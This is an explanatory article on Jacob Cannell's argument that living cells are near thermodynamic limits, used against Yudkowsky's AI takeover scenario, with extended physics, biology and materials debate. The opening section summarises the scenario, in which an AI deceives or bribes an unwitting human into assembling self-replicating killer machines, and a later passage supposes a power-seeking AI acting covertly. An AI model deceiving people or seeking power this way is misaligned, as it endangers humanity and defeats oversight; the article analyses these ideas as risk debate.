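# Jacob Cannell's Argument That Cells Are Near-Optimal Nanotechnology, and Its Bearing on AI Takeover

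## Cannell's claim and the takeover scenario it answers

The claim that living cells are near-optimal nanotechnology is an objection to one well-known account of how artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. In that account, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the air and kill everyone at once. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who works on machine learning and graphics chips, replied that cells already are such machines and use little more energy than the minimum physics allows, so no intelligence could build much better ones. He made the argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. Another user published a full-length reply about the efficiency of the brain on 24 April 2023, and Cannell published a partial rewrite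 of his post, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, on 27 April.

### Yudkowsky's scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the scenario in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to companies that turn them into proteins and ship them to customers. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know the client is an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a crude first nanofactory. That factory builds what Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria", self-replicating machines made of carbon bonded in a stiff, diamond-like framework. They run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They multiply, perhaps join into miniature rockets or jets to ride the jet stream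 around the world, enter human bloodstreams, hide there and attack when a timer runs out.

Yudkowsky uses this scenario to illustrate his more general claim that a sufficiently capable mind with any reasonable channel to the outside world can acquire overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. An AI that depends on power stations and chip factories run by people cannot kill those people without losing the power and chips it needs. Self-copying machines that live on air and sunlight would remove that dependence. He calls the scenario a lower bound, meaning that a cleverer system might find something worse. It also supports his view that humanity must get the goals of such a system right on the first critical try, because a failure would leave no one alive to learn from it.

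He writes that he chose nanotechnology as his example because detailed analysis of its physical possibilities already exists. Most of that analysis goes back to K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described tiny "assemblers" that bond atoms into chosen patterns. His later and more technical *Nanosystems* described factories, some small enough for a desk, in which arrays of molecular devices guide reactive molecules into place rather than letting them drift together in solution. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), an overview by a charity evaluator, lists the performance he projected: positioning to about a tenth of a nanometre, more than a million operations per device per second, a one-kilogram object assembled in under three hours, and production systems that double themselves in about the same time. Whether anyone can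 build such a thing remains in dispute. According to GiveWell, a review by the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but declined to treat them as a reliable forecast, while a Royal Society report dismissed the idea for lack of evidence. Drexler held that runaway replicators could arise only if somebody deliberately designed them.

### The argument in four steps

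Cannell's objection rests on a result from 1961, when the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computation that discards information is called irreversible, because nobody can recover its inputs from its output. For example, a sum of 7 could have come from 3 and 4 or from 5 and 2. A reversible computation keeps all the information needed to run it backwards, and in principle it can release less heat than the limit.

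In an earlier LessWrong thread, under Noosphere89's question *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* (2022), Cannell explained why a limit on computing should apply to a machine that moves atoms. Copying a value into a memory erases whatever the memory held before. On his account, assembly works the same way. Loose molecules in a solution could be in any of an enormous number of arrangements, while the finished structure is in only one, so the assembler has in effect written information into matter and erased what was there. The lost disorder must leave as heat. A cell that copies its DNA is therefore subject to the same bound as a chip that clears its memory.

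Cannell's argument also relies on Pareto-optimality, which his follow-up post defines through ordinary engineering. A design is Pareto-optimal when no change can improve it on one measure that matters without making it worse on another. For example, a heavier car protects its passengers better but burns more fuel. A young technology is far from Pareto-optimal and can improve on several measures at once, while a mature one can usually improve on one measure only by getting worse on another.

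The argument about cells takes up a single short paragraph of the April post, in a section with the punning title "Moore room at the Bottom". Set out in order, with its conclusion added, it runs:

1. Cells copy DNA, and in general do the robotic work of rearranging matter, using close to the minimum energy.
2. For replicators, and for nanoscale robots generally, thermodynamic efficiency (how close a process comes to the least energy that physics allows for it) is the dominant constraint, and biology is already Pareto-optimal there.
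3. So no superintelligence will ever create strong nanotech that significantly improves on the thermodynamic efficiency of biology.
4. So the route to sudden takeover through nanomachines fails.

Step 1 is an empirical claim that can be tested by measuring how much energy cells use. Step 2 is more of an assertion. In an earlier answer on the forum to the question *Will nanotech/biotech be what leads to AI doom?*, Cannell named energy efficiency and information storage density as two fundamental limits on robots, and said that cells are at the physical limit on both. He did not explain why these should matter more to a replicator than speed, toughness or the ability to survive inside a human body. Under his definition of Pareto-optimality, a machine could beat a cell on any of those measures by using more energy, and step 1 would still be true.

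Cannell's only qualification to step 3 is that a superintelligence might manage it by rewriting the laws of physics. His claim is stronger than his premises allow, because he excludes reversible machines, which the laws of physics permit. Drexler's projections include logic gates that dissipate less than 10⁻²¹ joules per switching operation. That is below the Landauer limit at room temperature, so the gates would work only if they avoided erasing bits. Cannell excludes reversible computers partly because he considers them impractical in the near future, since known designs are slower, larger and less tolerant of noise. He also regards nanotechnology of Yudkowsky's kind as fundamentally robotic, so it would mainly transform matter irreversibly, whatever its onboard computer does. The second reason is the better one for a machine built to copy itself, but both leave room for improvement in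 the part of the machine that computes.

In the more cautious follow-up, Cannell calls nanotech "probably mostly a pipe dream" and concludes that it is very unlikely to deliver gains of many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in a short time. This version allows for an improvement that takes decades, which the "ever" in the first post rules out.

### From efficiency to takeover

Cannell argues least for step 4. His paragraph on cells stops at step 3, and he states the conclusion only at the end of the post, where he tells readers that they will probably not die in a nanotech holocaust. The inference holds if the scenario needs machines that use far less energy than cells. In Cannell's reconstruction of Yudkowsky's view, the machines have two jobs, and energy matters much more for one than for the other.

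One use of nanotechnology in the takeover scenario is to supply computing power. Cannell takes Yudkowsky to be describing "foom", a process in which an AI slightly smarter than people improves its own code until it runs out of software gains, then uses nanotechnology to build vastly better hardware. In the comments under the April post, he gave a rough estimate of the power this would take. Suppose an AI on current chips needs 10 kilowatts to match one human brain, and overpowering humanity takes the equivalent of ten billion brains. The system would then draw 100 terawatts, several times what the world consumes. Hardware a million times more efficient would bring that down to 100 megawatts, which one power station can supply. But that gain is not possible if cells are near the limit and brains are reasonably good computers for things made of cells. The claim about brains is a separate dispute,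 in which he and Yudkowsky differ by a factor of about a million. If both conditions hold, feasible nanotechnology would resemble biology, and Cannell expects the result to look like a million brains in vats, energy-efficient but so slow that they would need years or decades to learn anything.

This is a real argument, though it depends heavily on the figure of ten billion brains. One commenter answered that nobody would defend such a number and that it was at least five orders of magnitude too high. Cannell replied that he was estimating the intellectual work needed to invent a new basis for computing, and granted that taking over the world in some sense would probably require less. Others objected that an AI without efficient hardware could build more of the ordinary kind. Cannell accepted that energy is not an especially tight constraint on early AGI, but thought that expanding through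 chip factories would be far too slow for a takeover within days.

The other job is to kill people, and efficiency seems much less relevant to that. The diamondoid bacteria in *AGI Ruin* have to replicate, spread, hide and be lethal, but they don't have to spend less energy per copy than real bacteria do. The person who had asked the earlier question about nanotech and biotech objected to Cannell that the Landauer limit restricts computation, while the worry was about something that copies itself. Cannell answered that there is already an "efficient market" for replicators, and he called the latest pandemic a minor blip. He seems to have meant that evolution has tried so many replicators for so long that no easy way to outcompete the existing ones remains. That may well be right, but it is an argument from natural selection and doesn't depend on the Landauer limit. It also concerns organisms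 selected for spreading, and a designer who wanted people dead would have a different goal. A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that viruses do not aim to kill their hosts, and often do better by keeping them alive.

### Strong and weak nanotech

Cannell's claim depends heavily on what he means by nanotechnology. In the Noosphere89 thread, he defined strong nanotech as artificial cells that do everything biological cells do, but orders of magnitude better, above all by replicating much faster and using much less energy. He wrote that if biology is Pareto-optimal at what it does, only weak nanotech is possible, and that weak nanotech is just an unnecessary new name for bioengineering.

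He explained the difference using chip manufacturing, where each generation is traditionally labelled by a length in nanometres that shrinks from one to the next. The 32-nanometre generation was not Pareto-optimal, because a later one could do pretty much everything it did, only better. Strong nanotech would improve on the living cell in the same way, but Cannell thinks no such successor exists because evolution has already gone through the equivalent generations. He trusts natural selection in general, describing it as subtle and superhuman, and thinks a person who believes they have found a design flaw in an organism is probably wrong. He cites the inverted retina of the vertebrate eye, which was long a textbook example of bad design but which he considers optimal.

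The comparison fits a successor that does everything its predecessor did. DirectedEvolution, a biomedical engineering student who debated Cannell in the same thread, doubted that a nanomachine would need to do that, since people would build one to reach some human goal by other means, not to copy the DNA of *E. coli*. Cannell answered that his claim concerned only biological goals and that human uses of biology were irrelevant to it. This reply defends the claim about cells but somewhat weakens the conclusion about AI. A weapon has no biological goals, and a machine that is worse than a bacterium at most of what bacteria do might still be better at the one thing its designer wants. The label "weak" also does not indicate how much harm such a machine could do, as Cannell's own remarks on biotechnology make plain.

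### What Cannell does not claim

Cannell accepts that an AGI could kill much of humanity with advanced biological weapons, such as an engineered supervirus. He sets this aside because Yudkowsky's model is about diamond machines, and in the comments he called the passage a tangent he felt compelled to include because someone always brings up superviruses. In his answer on nanotech and biotech, he described novel viruses as well within the reach of "boring" biotechnology and potentially quite dangerous. But in a single sentence of the post, he says he expects humanity to be very difficult to kill this way, mostly because he starts from the belief that biology is extremely efficient, and to become harder to kill each year as ordinary AI improves.

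He also doubts that a hostile AI would want to try. He sees humans as efficient general-purpose robots who would stay useful to the economy long after machines in data centres had taken most of the better-paid intellectual work. An AI that sought power would therefore do better to act covertly. If AI does cause human extinction, Cannell expects it to happen slowly, as machines outcompete people economically. He tells his readers that they will probably die when they can no longer afford the technology that keeps them alive.

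Some readers took the April post for a general dismissal of AI risk because of its tone; it calls Yudkowsky's model "brazenly naively overconfident". Cannell corrected them in the comments, saying that he regards AI as the dominant risk facing humanity. He put the probability of doom at perhaps 5 to 10 percent and attributed a figure above 50 percent to Yudkowsky. He added that the difference "doesn't obviously cash out into major policy differences".

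## Physical theory and measurement: how close cells come to the minimum energy

Step 1 of Cannell's argument is that cells use close to the minimum energy to rearrange matter. This step compares the energy a cell uses for a task with the least that physics allows. Everyone in the dispute accepts that a minimum exists. Johnston (2012), in *Wiping data will cost you energy*, reported the first measurement of the heat from erasing a single bit. Physicists trapped a tiny bead in a pair of wells made with a laser and tracked it as it flipped between them. Biochemists also know fairly well how much energy cells use. The hard part is choosing the right minimum, because depending on the choice, cells waste either almost none of their energy or more than 99 percent of it.

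### Cannell's evidence

Cannell gave his evidence in the Noosphere89 thread, and most of it concerned ATP, the molecule whose breakdown supplies most of the energy for work inside cells. He puts the energy of one ATP at about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or roughly 1 electronvolt (eV, strictly 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), and takes 1 eV as the practical minimum for handling one bit reliably. By his figures, a cell uses about one ATP to read a DNA base pair, which holds two bits, and one ATP to attach a methyl group, a small chemical tag that stores one bit. If 1 eV per bit is the minimum, the cell could hardly use less energy than it does.

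He also offered a calculation for a whole bacterium, using numbers from an engineering paper called *Science and Engineering Beyond Moore's Law*. A cell of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, runs on 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ watts and takes 2,400 seconds to copy itself, so one copy uses about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules. At the Landauer limit, that energy is enough to erase about 10¹¹ bits. The paper's estimate of the information in a bacterium is also about 10¹¹ bits, which would mean that the cell wastes almost no energy.

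The match is less impressive than it looks. Another participant objected that the estimate covers the exact position of every atom, whereas a bacterium only has to function. Cannell agreed that the estimate was too high, perhaps by one or a few orders of magnitude, but thought the method was sound. Each tenfold cut in the estimated information, however, makes the cell's energy use ten times larger relative to the minimum. The calculation also assumes a different energy per bit from the argument about ATP. At 1 eV per bit, the same energy would be enough for only about two billion erasures, so a bacterium that performed 10¹¹ of them would be using a fiftieth of the supposed minimum energy.

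### England's minimum for a whole bacterium

A participant in the thread then pointed to a more careful treatment. Jeremy England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived a minimum for the heat that a self-replicating thing must release. England, a physicist at MIT, started from the fact that the laws governing individual particles work equally well forwards and backwards. A process that practically never runs backwards must therefore increase the total entropy (roughly, disorder) of the world, and the rarer the reversal, the larger the increase. In symbols:

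Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(1/p)

Here Q is the average heat released, ΔS is the change in entropy of the bacterium and its broth, and p is the probability that the whole process reverses itself in the same length of time.

To apply this to *E. coli*, England had to estimate the chance that two bacteria turn back into one bacterium and some broth. Nobody has seen that happen, so he substituted an event he judged more likely: within one 20-minute division, water breaks every link between amino acids in a cell's proteins. There are about 1.6 billion such links, and each lasts about 600 years. In a preprint with the same title, England (2012) calculated a minimum of about 75 kT of heat per link. Measurements on growing bacteria gave 220 kT, less than three times as much. The published version lowered the minimum to 42 kT, and MIT News, in *How quickly can a bacterium grow*, reported that *E. coli* produces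 at most about six times the heat it needs to. Cannell cited the sixfold figure as support for his argument. England thought the true gap might be smaller, because he had ignored how unlikely it is for exhaled carbon dioxide to turn back into oxygen.

England's minimum applies to a replicator that grows as fast and lasts as long as *E. coli*, and a more durable replicator would have a higher minimum. He compared a self-copying RNA molecule with a hypothetical DNA version. The RNA doubles in an hour and has a half-life of about four years, which gives a minimum of 7 kilocalories per mole, against the roughly 10 that the reaction releases. DNA has a half-life of some 30 million years, so its minimum would be 16, more than the reaction releases. If this reasoning is right, a diamond-like replicator would have to release more heat per bond than a bacterium growing at the same speed, because it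 would be harder to break down. This supports Cannell's argument only slightly, because the minimum grows with the logarithm of durability. In England's example, a molecule millions of times more durable needs little more than twice the heat.

The general inequality has held up. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives England's central relation using deterministic instead of random particle motion.

 

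Critics have instead questioned the probability that England used. *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III* (2016) argues that a true reversal would have to undo every event of the cell's replication in order, and that the death of a cell does not count as such a reversal. It also says that no remotely reasonable estimate of the reversal's probability exists. It adds that an organism gives off heat merely by staying alive, which a model of replication alone does not capture.

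Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, went further, arguing that England's result does not set the limit people usually take from it. On the usual reading, the entropy produced per copy must be at least ln(g/δ), where g is the replicator's growth rate and δ its decay rate. This requires decay to mean a return to the exact starting ingredients. But if a replicator can fall apart into those ingredients unaided, they can also form it unaided, and thermodynamics ties the rates of these two processes together. If replicators disappear mainly through such decay, they also appear mainly through spontaneous formation rather than copying, so they hardly count as replicators.

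Real organisms decay into other waste products, at rates that have no fixed relation to the heat of copying. *E. coli* cells die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. Kolchinsky put that rate into the formula and got a minimum of 7.6 kT for a whole bacterium, which is less than the energy of one ATP and about 50 billion times smaller than the actual figure. He concluded that the comparison is meaningless, not that bacteria are that wasteful. England's sixfold figure avoids this problem by using the breakage of every protein link, but it then depends on a guess about an event with a probability of roughly e to the minus 67 billion, so it is weak evidence that cells are near a limit.

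### What it costs to write a protein

The answer is firmer for the narrower task of making a protein. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells across the range of life*, treated this task as writing a string in a 20-letter alphabet. The ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, takes amino acids from a mixed pool and joins them in the order a gene specifies. The minimum energy for this is kT times the drop in entropy from a random string to the one correct string.

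Choosing one of 20 equally likely amino acids takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. At 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, the minimum energy is 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The cell uses four ATP for each amino acid, two to attach it to its carrier molecule and two to join it to the chain. Together these supply 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 26 times the minimum.

Copying DNA is further from the minimum, although it is the example Cannell chose for step 1. Each DNA letter is one of four, so it carries two bits, and copying it takes at least 5.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Kempes and colleagues estimate that cells actually use 12 ATP per letter, or 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is 165 times the minimum.

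These minimums are probably too low, since they leave out the energy needed to collect molecules from a three-dimensional solution into a line. Kempes and colleagues tried a partial correction by treating every molecule as distinguishable. This raised the minimum for protein by a factor of only 1.6, but raised the one for DNA tenfold, which would bring DNA copying down to about 16 times the minimum. However, cells also have to replace damaged proteins, which moves them further from the minimum. The smallest bacteria use so much energy on repairs that each useful amino acid takes over ten times as much energy as in the largest bacteria, where the energy per amino acid approaches that used by the ribosome alone.

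Applied to England's figures, the same measure implies that the whole *E. coli* bacterium spends about 70 times the minimum energy, compared with six times by England's measure. The bacterium releases 220 kT of heat for each amino acid link in a new cell, and choosing the amino acid requires only 3 kT.

Whether 26 times the minimum counts as near depends on the claim being tested. It is very efficient by engineering standards, since Kempes and colleagues found that the best supercomputers of the time were several orders of magnitude less efficient per operation. It also rules out a machine that makes proteins from the same random pool with a thousandth of the energy. That supports Cannell's cautious claim that nanotechnology is very unlikely to bring gains of many orders of magnitude, but not the claim that no significant improvement is possible. Cannell said in the thread that he counts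 efficiency differences in orders of magnitude, and by that standard protein synthesis is more than one order from the minimum and DNA copying more than two.

Some of the gap is surely unavoidable. A process reaches the theoretical minimum only if it is thermodynamically reversible, which in practice means it runs extremely slowly and goes backwards nearly as often as forwards. A cell that has to divide in 20 minutes must use extra energy to keep its reactions fast and moving forwards, but the calculation does not show how much. Kempes and colleagues thought it at least conceivable that evolution, or another origin of life, could have produced a more efficient process than the ribosome. They also cautioned that their figures do not prove that natural selection favoured efficiency here, since most chemical processes that do the same job might be about as efficient.

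### Objections from the thread

DirectedEvolution, the student who debated Cannell, argued that one ATP carries almost 30 times the Landauer limit, so copying could in theory use about a tenth as much energy. Cannell answered that DirectedEvolution had confused the limit for unreliable bits with the higher limit for reliable ones. In *Brain Efficiency*, his long post on the brain, he says the minimum energy for a bit rises with its reliability, from 0.02 eV if it is wrong almost half the time to 0.1 eV if it is wrong 1 percent of the time and 1 eV if errors must be extremely rare.

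The ribosome is hard to reconcile with the top of that scale. At 1 eV per bit, 4.3 bits would require 4.3 eV, but the ribosome's four ATP provide about 2 eV, less than half of the supposed minimum. At 0.1 eV per bit, the minimum falls to 0.43 eV, and the ribosome uses nearly five times that. Cells can tolerate occasional errors, so a figure in this range is probably the fairest version of Cannell's claim, and it would make the ribosome very efficient. But it assumes that greater reliability requires more energy, which his critics dispute.

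DirectedEvolution also suspected publication bias, since a finding that some mechanism is far from optimal might never reach a journal. Cannell thought the reverse more likely, because inefficiency in a process under strong selection would be surprising and so worth reporting. He mentioned papers on a wasteful enzyme in photosynthesis. The published 165-fold figure for DNA supports his point about publication but weakens his broader claim that cells are near-optimal.

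Cannell acknowledged a further gap in his case. He distinguished the efficiency of individual parts from the efficiency of the design that combines them. Two circuits can add the same numbers with equally good components, yet one may need a thousand times as many. He said he had mostly avoided the question of design because it is harder to analyse, and relied on the *E. coli* calculation to cover it. Another participant suggested that a replicator might need fewer atoms and bonds than a cell, or might start from more complex ready-made molecules, and so have less to assemble. The energy used per amino acid has no bearing on either possibility.

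The most ambitious objection appeals to reversible computing. One commenter in a later LessWrong discussion estimated that it could cut energy use by about fifteen orders of magnitude, but said that no suitable materials exist yet. In a 2023 exchange about the brain, Cannell had called reversible computing irrelevant to nanotechnology because a replicator's main work, copying its instructions and building its body, is necessarily irreversible. By his account, a replicator could avoid releasing heat during assembly only by storing a useless record of how its raw materials were originally arranged, and this record would grow with everything it built.

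This is a good answer to the claim that replicators could go far below the Landauer limit, but it doesn't rule out their getting closer to the limit than cells do. As Kempes and colleagues point out, an operation can discard information and still be thermodynamically reversible, in which case it dissipates exactly the minimum energy. A better machine could therefore close the 26-fold gap, at least in principle.

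### The brain as a test of the method

Cannell made his claim about cells in a paragraph and some forum comments, but *Brain Efficiency* applies the same reasoning at length, and people with relevant training checked it closely. In it, he concluded that the brain is probably within about an order of magnitude of the energy limits for a computer of its size. Yudkowsky had put the gap at about six orders of magnitude.

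Yudkowsky objected that the biology looks far too wasteful for Cannell's figure to be right. Each signal across a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, involves around 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, which the cell then has to pump back. Thousands of ions also flow through the membrane, and the cell spends ATP to pump them out. Each of these steps is irreversible. He could not see how such a system could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the maximum efficiency.

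Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than a one-bit operation, because it reads a stored connection strength, multiplies the incoming signal by it, updates the stored value and amplifies the result. He estimated that multiplying to 8-bit precision with physical quantities rather than digits takes about 100,000 charge carriers, close to the number of ions that cross the membrane. Yudkowsky answered that this did not explain why the job should need so many. Another commenter thought that Cannell had confused the computation needed to simulate a synapse with the computation it performs.

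That criticism seems right about fundamental limits. The brain is extremely wasteful if a synaptic event counts as one bit, and Kempes and colleagues cite estimates that synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the Landauer limit. But it is close to optimal if the event counts as a precise analogue multiplication, and physics doesn't determine which description is correct. Cannell told Yudkowsky that he was not certain the brain was almost as efficient as physically possible, and that he was more confident it was reasonably efficient given its trade-offs.

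The dispute over reliable bits had a clearer outcome. In a LessWrong reply of 24 April 2023, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil argued that reliably erasing a bit need take only about 0.02 eV. Cannell's figure of 1 eV came partly from Michael Frank, a researcher on reversible computing. DaemonicSigil pointed out that Frank assumed a computer that loses all the energy representing a bit when it erases the bit, whereas a better machine could recover most of that energy. By this accounting, an 8-bit digital multiplication needs less than 0.32 eV, compared with roughly 6,000 eV in Cannell's analogue estimate.

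DaemonicSigil then simulated the process in *time and energy costs to erase a bit*. The bit is stored by which side of an energy barrier a particle is on, and the barrier must be about 50 kT high to protect the bit from thermal noise. Simply forcing the particle over the barrier to erase the bit took about 20 kT on average in the simulation. But the barrier isn't needed once the bit is no longer needed, so DaemonicSigil gradually removed it before resetting the particle. This reduced the energy to 0.81 kT, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.69 kT, with an error rate of one in 10¹⁵. The process was slow, taking about 1,200 times the typical interval between the particle's jumps.

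Cannell objected that the simulation left out the energy needed to move the barrier, and that an average energy is of little use for judging what it takes to erase one particular bit. DaemonicSigil replied that the barrier moves in the same way every time, so its motion creates no new information to erase, and that the low error rate applies to each bit. Frank later joined the discussion and explained that his figure was for conventional designs, and that more complicated methods can in theory get closer to the Landauer limit. He added that these methods generally take more time, and that most analyses ignore the energy needed to control them, which can be substantial.

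So 1 eV per bit is an engineering figure for conventional computers. Cannell accepted a version of this criticism, saying he should be more careful to write "limits for conventional computation", which was pretty much always what he meant. This matters for cells too, because without a physical requirement for extra energy to ensure reliability, DirectedEvolution's observation that ATP carries almost 30 times the Landauer limit stands.

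Cannell's model of wires held up less well. He treated a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use the energy of a bit to pass a signal on. This gives a minimum of about 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) per bit per millimetre, even with elaborate error correction. A user called spxtr checked this figure against a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. With 1 watt of signal going in, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry about 160 billion bits per second. That is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times below Cannell's minimum.

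A thick cable is enough to refute a minimum that supposedly follows from physics, even though it is a poor substitute for a nerve fibre or the wiring on a chip. Nor did spxtr suggest that either could match the cable's energy efficiency. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, explained that the model fails because the voltage in a short wire rises along the whole length practically at once, so there is no chain of separate bits for each tile to copy and erase. Cannell's predictions do agree well with the energy that real chip wires use. One commenter found the agreement too good to be a coincidence, but spxtr attributed that energy use to a wide range of engineering constraints.

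Much of this debate took place in a contest that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an admirer of Cannell's analysis, set up to have its technical claims checked. It drew more than a hundred comments. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he awarded $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil (who had first suggested testing a cable), with part of the money coming from Cannell. Gietelink Oldenziel called himself a layman and awarded the prizes for new and substantial arguments, without ruling on who was right. He had once been convinced enough by Cannell's view to give a talk on it, but the contest left him "much more skeptical". He now thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and computers sensible and important.

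## Engineered materials and laboratory work: can machines outdo cells in other ways?

Step 2 of Cannell's argument is that energy efficiency is the dominant constraint on a replicator, but a machine could still beat a cell on other measures by using more energy. Cannell doubts that this possibility is much cause for worry. In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, he described the efficiency of cells as an airtight argument "not against the possibility of nanotech, but against the promise of nanotech". Whether it is airtight depends on what a designer might want besides energy efficiency and what resources the designer has.

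### Evolution's constraints and an engineer's

The Pareto-optimal designs for a given job make up its Pareto frontier, which depends on the chosen measures and constraints. Adding a measure can bring designs that looked inferior onto the frontier, and removing a constraint can move the whole frontier outwards. As one LessWrong commenter pointed out, being on the frontier doesn't protect an organism from competitors. An efficient, slow-growing microbe and a wasteful, fast-growing one can both be Pareto-optimal, but the fast one will take over wherever food is plentiful.

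Living things have to grow from elements they can find nearby and assemble themselves in water. Their designs also have to descend from their parents' designs through small changes. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), quantifies the last constraint. A mutation that improves reproduction by 3 percent, a large effect, has only a 6 percent chance of spreading through a whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 768 generations to reach all of 100,000 interbreeding organisms. If an improvement requires five genes together, and a tenth of the population carries each one, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, so natural selection can hardly favour the combination. The supplement's best example is a fifteen-foot nerve that links a giraffe's brain to its throat by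 running down the neck, around the aorta and back up. The route was direct in fish, and no series of small, useful changes has straightened it, though an engineer could simply move the nerve.

Cannell accepts that engineers can beat biology when its constraints don't apply. He has said that jets and chip factories outperform living things because self-replicating cells don't have to build them. This is a substantial concession, but it helps Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because people build jets in factories, with furnaces and imported alloys. The machines in Yudkowsky's scenario have to copy themselves from air and sunlight, so they still need common elements and must make all their own parts. bhauth, who writes about chemistry and engineering on LessWrong, notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, although iron is more common than most elements. A replicator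 made mostly of metal would grow far more slowly. The constraint engineers certainly escape is evolution's need to change designs through small, inherited steps.

Designers have much more freedom with machines that don't copy themselves. In 1998 Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, published a design for an artificial red blood cell, a pressure tank of diamond or corundum about a micron across. He calculated that the tank could withstand 100,000 atmospheres. At only 1,000 atmospheres, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of red blood cells, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours. Nobody has built one, and the supplement says the exact design may well not work. But if Freitas is even roughly right, a machine could beat a cell by two orders of magnitude on the measure its user cares about, and Cannell's limit on energy would have no bearing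 on it.

### Photosynthesis and solar panels

Both cells and machines can capture energy from sunlight. A field crop typically stores about 1 percent of the year's sunlight as plant matter, while an ordinary commercial solar panel turns about 20 percent of the light that reaches it into electricity. In the 2023 discussion, one commenter cited solar panels as evidence that designers can easily beat cells.

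bhauth replied that the comparison is unfair because a plant makes sugar, not electricity. The early stage of photosynthesis turns light into ATP and NADPH, a molecule that carries electrons for building sugar, and bhauth said, without giving figures, that this stage is slightly more efficient than a typical panel. To match the whole process, the panel would also have to power equipment that takes carbon dioxide out of the air, splits water and combines the products into chemicals. Each of these steps loses energy.

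The comparison also leaves out how the collector is made. An alga can produce a complete new solar collector, along with the machinery for making the next one, in less than a day, whereas making a panel requires mines, furnaces and factories. Engineers have clearly beaten plants at turning sunlight into usable power, but nobody has done it with a device that builds itself. The engineers' lead matters even if energy is the dominant constraint, because a replicator that lives on sunlight has to collect energy as well as use it sparingly.

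### The strength of proteins and diamond

Yudkowsky's case for better replicators rests mainly on materials. For years he had said that weak van der Waals forces, which he likened to static cling, hold proteins together, and that a designed machine could instead use covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. Breaking a covalent bond typically takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole, compared with about 10 for a hydrogen bond and 0.4 to 4 for a van der Waals attraction.

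In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal objected that Yudkowsky's claim was false as worded. A protein is a chain of amino acids joined by covalent bonds. Weaker forces fold the chain into shape, helped in some proteins by covalent bonds between sulphur atoms. titotal worried that anyone with a background in chemistry who heard Yudkowsky's claim would dismiss the rest of what he said.

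Yudkowsky answered on 6 December 2023 that a structure is only as strong as its weakest links, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are no stronger than the tape. On this reading, a protein's strength depends on how easily it loses its shape or comes away from its neighbours, not on the strength of its chain. By one commenter's figures, which support him, unfolding a typical protein takes only about 21 to 63 kilojoules per mole, much less than breaking a single covalent bond. titotal later revised the criticism to distinguish the strength of a protein's chain from that of its fold.

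However, weak bonds can add up. An organic chemist wrote to titotal that if you try to pull one long strand out of a collagen or Kevlar fibre, it snaps before it slides free. The many hydrogen bonds along its length together hold more firmly than the single covalent chain. bhauth makes the same point about wood in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*. The cellulose fibres in wood are attached to their surroundings over a large surface, much as carbon fibres are in epoxy resin. bhauth argues that evolution has produced strong materials where strength was useful. Spider silk can have a higher tensile strength than steel of the same volume, and the structural parts of wood can have a higher one than steel of the same mass.

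More fundamentally, Yudkowsky argued that evolution rarely produces strongly bonded designs. A mutation in a loosely folded protein often yields a slightly different protein that still works, while a tightly bonded structure offers fewer useful variations. He suggested that enzymes for making diamond might need only three things to go right at once, but that natural selection would struggle to find even that combination. He also noted that the freely rotating wheel seems to have evolved only three times. bhauth replied that three mutations are not especially hard to get, and listed several other proteins that rotate, including some that unwind DNA. bhauth thinks animals lack diamond bones because diamond, unlike calcium phosphate, doesn't form from ions that dissolve in water.

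Yudkowsky had already conceded in his comment that "static cling" does not explain why bone is weaker than diamond, since the ionic bonds in bone are about as strong as the bonds in diamond. He attributed the difference mainly to bone's irregular structure and fault lines. A commenter then pointed out that strength, the load a material can bear, differs from toughness, the energy it can absorb before it breaks. Diamond is strong but brittle. Yudkowsky said he had not expected a diamond rod to break before a bone one under a sudden blow, and that this would change his view of which metaphors were valid. The supplement says that although diamond is more fragile than iron and materials involve trade-offs, as a note acknowledges, natural selection is "nowhere near the edge of those tradeoffs".

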